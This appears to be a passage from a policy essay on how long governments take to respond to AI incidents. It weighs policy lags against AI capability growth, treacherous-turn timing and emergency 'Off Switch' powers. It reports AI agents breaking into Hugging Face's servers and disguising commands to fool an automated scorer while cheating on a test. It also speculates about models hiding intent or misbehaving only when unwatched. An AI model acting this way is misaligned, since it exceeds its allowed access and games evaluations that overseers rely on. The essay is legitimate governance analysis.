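In the 2026 intrusions, the delay came at different steps. After the Medicare intrusion in Australia, detection and reporting took more than three months before politicians could openly debate a response. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the public knew within ten days which company was responsible, and nearly all the delay since then has been in Congress and the White House.

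These steps can also get slower as a technology spreads. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains this with the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. An AI accident in 2030 might be clearer evidence than one in 2026 and still take longer to act on, because hospitals, banks and armies would by then rely on the system responsible.

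### How long governments have taken

One way to judge how much a delay matters is to calculate how much AI would improve during it. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of this measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. With a doubling time of four months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) during a delay of m months.

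| Event | Binding measure | Lag in months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | US law requiring safety evidence before sale, June 1938 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 times |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaty requiring states to report nuclear accidents, October 1986 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 times |
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 16.8 | 4.2 | 18 times |
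| Fukushima, March 2011 | German nuclear exit, August 2011 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | No federal measure by 2 December 2026 | More than 4.7 | More than 1.2 | More than 2.3 times |

If an AI law took as long to pass as the one that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would be written for models that can do an hour's work but apply to models that can do more than two days' work.

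The table makes governments look faster than they usually are, because most disasters lead to no law and so have no lag to record. American and German legislators had also been working on the subjects of their laws for years before the disasters.

Some of these measures also did less, or took longer, than the table suggests. The Chernobyl treaty required governments to tell their neighbours about an accident but did not make any reactor safer. A separate convention on nuclear safety took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on tankers but let some older ships operate without them until 2015.

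The conversion into doublings has serious limits, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would make the *Exxon Valdez* lag equivalent to a factor of 54. Its estimate of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 gives a factor of only six. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the strongest models had reached that length by May 2026, so nobody can be sure that the trend has continued. The conversion also gives absurd results over long lags. At a steady doubling every four months, task length would grow by a factor of about three billion in the decade between Chernobyl and the nuclear safety convention.

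A model that can do a four-day programming job is not four times as dangerous as one that can do a one-day job. It may still be bad at hiding, raising money or running without its developer's computers. A law also need not go out of date each time models improve. A duty to report intrusions, for example, would apply to stronger and weaker models alike.

If AI research did speed up tenfold, however, and task length kept pace, task length would double about twelve times even in the 148 days that Germany needed. Whether a legislature took five months or seventeen would then hardly matter. Only measures that officials could apply at once, like the June order against Anthropic, would be useful.

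### Whether weaker systems will fail first

Bostrom wrote before developers began to replace their models every few months. A model that expects its developer to retrain or retire it soon has less reason to wait. In the comparison above, if s falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, waiting has a 3 percent chance of success and acting now has a 5 percent chance. The model would then act early and probably fail, which would give people a warning.

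This reply fails if the model's successors would share its aims, because the model then loses little by leaving the attempt to them. Chan and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems doing AI research could "poison" the development of later systems. A model that could pass on its aims this way would have a reason to wait.

Uneven abilities are another reason to expect early failures. Current models can be excellent at programming but poor at judging a situation, so one might try something far beyond its abilities. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. The agents broke into the company's servers but misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat on, and they acted well before they could have stopped OpenAI from switching them off.

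The attack is much weaker evidence about AI systems that would hide their intentions. Investigators found that the agents were trying to do well on a test. A system preparing a treacherous turn would have had strong reason to leave Hugging Face alone, since the attack achieved nothing and led OpenAI to tighten its controls. The agents' behaviour is better described as misconduct by systems with no evident long-term plan. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it unclear whether observed misbehaviour, such as a chatbot's threats against a user, foreshadows a loss of control.

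Some details of the attack do point towards concealment. Agents sometimes disguised their commands to fool an automated scorer, and they could use the same skill to fool a person. Even visible misbehaviour serves as a warning only if someone is looking for it.

Developers' next steps could make the evidence harder to interpret. If they train their models not to break into other systems and the intrusions stop, the models may have lost the inclination, or they may have learned to break in only when nobody is watching. Most people would probably assume the first explanation, as people do in Bostrom's story.

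Warnings can also come from human misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misuse can begin with a system that follows its instructions accurately. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, governments would have a warning whether or not any AI was hiding its aims. Governments might then restrict who can use powerful models. Some of those controls would also help against a system that escaped, but not against one still inside the company that built it.

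Early failures of some kind seem likely, since several have already happened, but they are much less certain to resemble the danger that follows.

### What preparation can shorten

Nobody can choose when a warning arrives, but governments can shorten every delay after it. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that useful warnings arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the point of no return is T years away, and the policy lag is L years. The chance that at least one warning comes early enough is

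1 − exp(−λ(T − L))

as long as T is greater than L. If it is not, the chance is zero. With one warning every two years on average and three years left, a lag of 17 months gives a 55 percent chance. Cutting the lag to five months raises it to 73 percent. With only one year left, the longer lag gives no chance at all, and the shorter one gives about 25 percent.

In the example, preparation is most valuable when time is short. The treacherous turn matters because if dangerous systems hide, λ is close to zero and a government gains almost nothing by acting faster.

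*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) looks for weaknesses in how the US government would handle three AI emergencies: loss of control, theft of a powerful model, and public release of a model that helps people build biological weapons. It divides the response into detecting the threat, informing senior officials, and acting on the information.

Employees of AI companies would often be the first to notice a problem. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose that officials interview them regularly and that the government place auditors inside the companies, as it places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. When they made the proposal, an executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not dangers they discovered in other ways. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Chan and colleagues find that the reporting rules in force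 in 2026 still don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies.

The information then has to reach someone who understands it. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might not know whom to tell, or that a senior one might dismiss the report. OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion met a similar delay in Australia. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with trained staff, which could probably have cut that delay from days to hours. Regular drills would show whether the hotline worked.

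In their loss-of-control scenario, the government should halt further development of the system, secure its weights against theft, and bring together experts on AI and national security, all within 48 hours. That is far faster than any law in the table, so officials would need the authority and a plan beforehand.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls such a capacity an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work when a government decides to. It could have several levels, so that a limited problem would not require a complete halt. One of the agenda's research questions is whether the US president could halt AI development tomorrow. The June order against Anthropic answers a small part of that question, because it showed that officials could take two models off the market within a day, but they did not try to stop anyone from training a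 model.

Legislatures can also make decisions in advance. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, recommend rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow. Until such laws exist, they say, companies should state which safety measures they will take if particular dangerous abilities appear. Everyone would then know beforehand what triggers the rules, and no official would have to be the first to declare an emergency.

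Triggers based on capabilities have an advantage if systems hide their aims, because regulators can act on what a model can do without having to catch it misbehaving. But capabilities are also difficult to establish. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, the model recognises when people are testing it. Legislators could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level of capability they fear, though this would cause more false alarms.

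American legislators would have to write much of this from scratch. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal laws, proposals and other documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described measures in any detail. The documents rarely discussed the risks of many AI agents interacting, which is what went wrong at OpenAI six months later. General laws, which the study leaves out, may fill some of these gaps.

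A government could also check whether its preparations work. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI systems that control robots and other machines, suggests measuring how long reports take to arrive and how long institutions take to respond. Ambulance services track their response times, and a ministry could publish similar figures for AI incidents.

### Powers that a government could abuse

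A power to stop AI development within hours would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. This worry applies to the June order, because officials already distrusted Anthropic. Someone might also seize control of such a power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how to protect an Off Switch from illegitimate power grabs and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other systems.

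These are good reasons to limit emergency powers, but not to leave the law as it is, since the June order needed no new law. A statute could require a published trigger, a written explanation, a hearing before a judge within days, and an expiry date. Officials would then have less freedom than they had in June to punish a company they dislike.

A judge who delays an order by a week protects a company from arbitrary treatment, but that week could matter in a real emergency. One compromise is to let a narrow order take effect immediately and require approval before officials extend it. This works better for measures that are easy to reverse, such as suspending one training run, than for irreversible ones, such as deleting a model.

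False alarms are a problem even when officials act honestly. If the first emergency halt turned out to be unnecessary, companies would have lost money and the public might ignore the next one. The different levels of an Off Switch would help, because mistakenly pausing one project does less damage than mistakenly halting the whole industry.

### Hoping for a disaster

Even if only a shock can move governments, it is wrong to hope for one, because people could die, and the victims would probably have had no say in AI policy. Some people may still be tempted, and hoping for a shock could corrupt their judgement. A campaigner who hoped for an accident might keep quiet about a flaw that could cause one, or exaggerate a minor incident and lose credibility before a serious one.

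Hoping for a disaster is also a poor way to get governments to act. An accident might not come in time, and governments might respond badly if it did. MIRI's agenda notes that an emergency could encourage serious efforts towards a halt only if humanity survives it. The larger the disaster needed to persuade a government, the greater the risk that it will already be too late to recover.

Governments can prepare for an accident without wanting one, and most of the measures above would be useful even if no disaster occurred. Incident reporting can reveal a flaw while it is still small, and a trigger based on a capability test can take effect before anyone is hurt. Preparation can also begin long before a warning shot, as it did for the ozone treaty.
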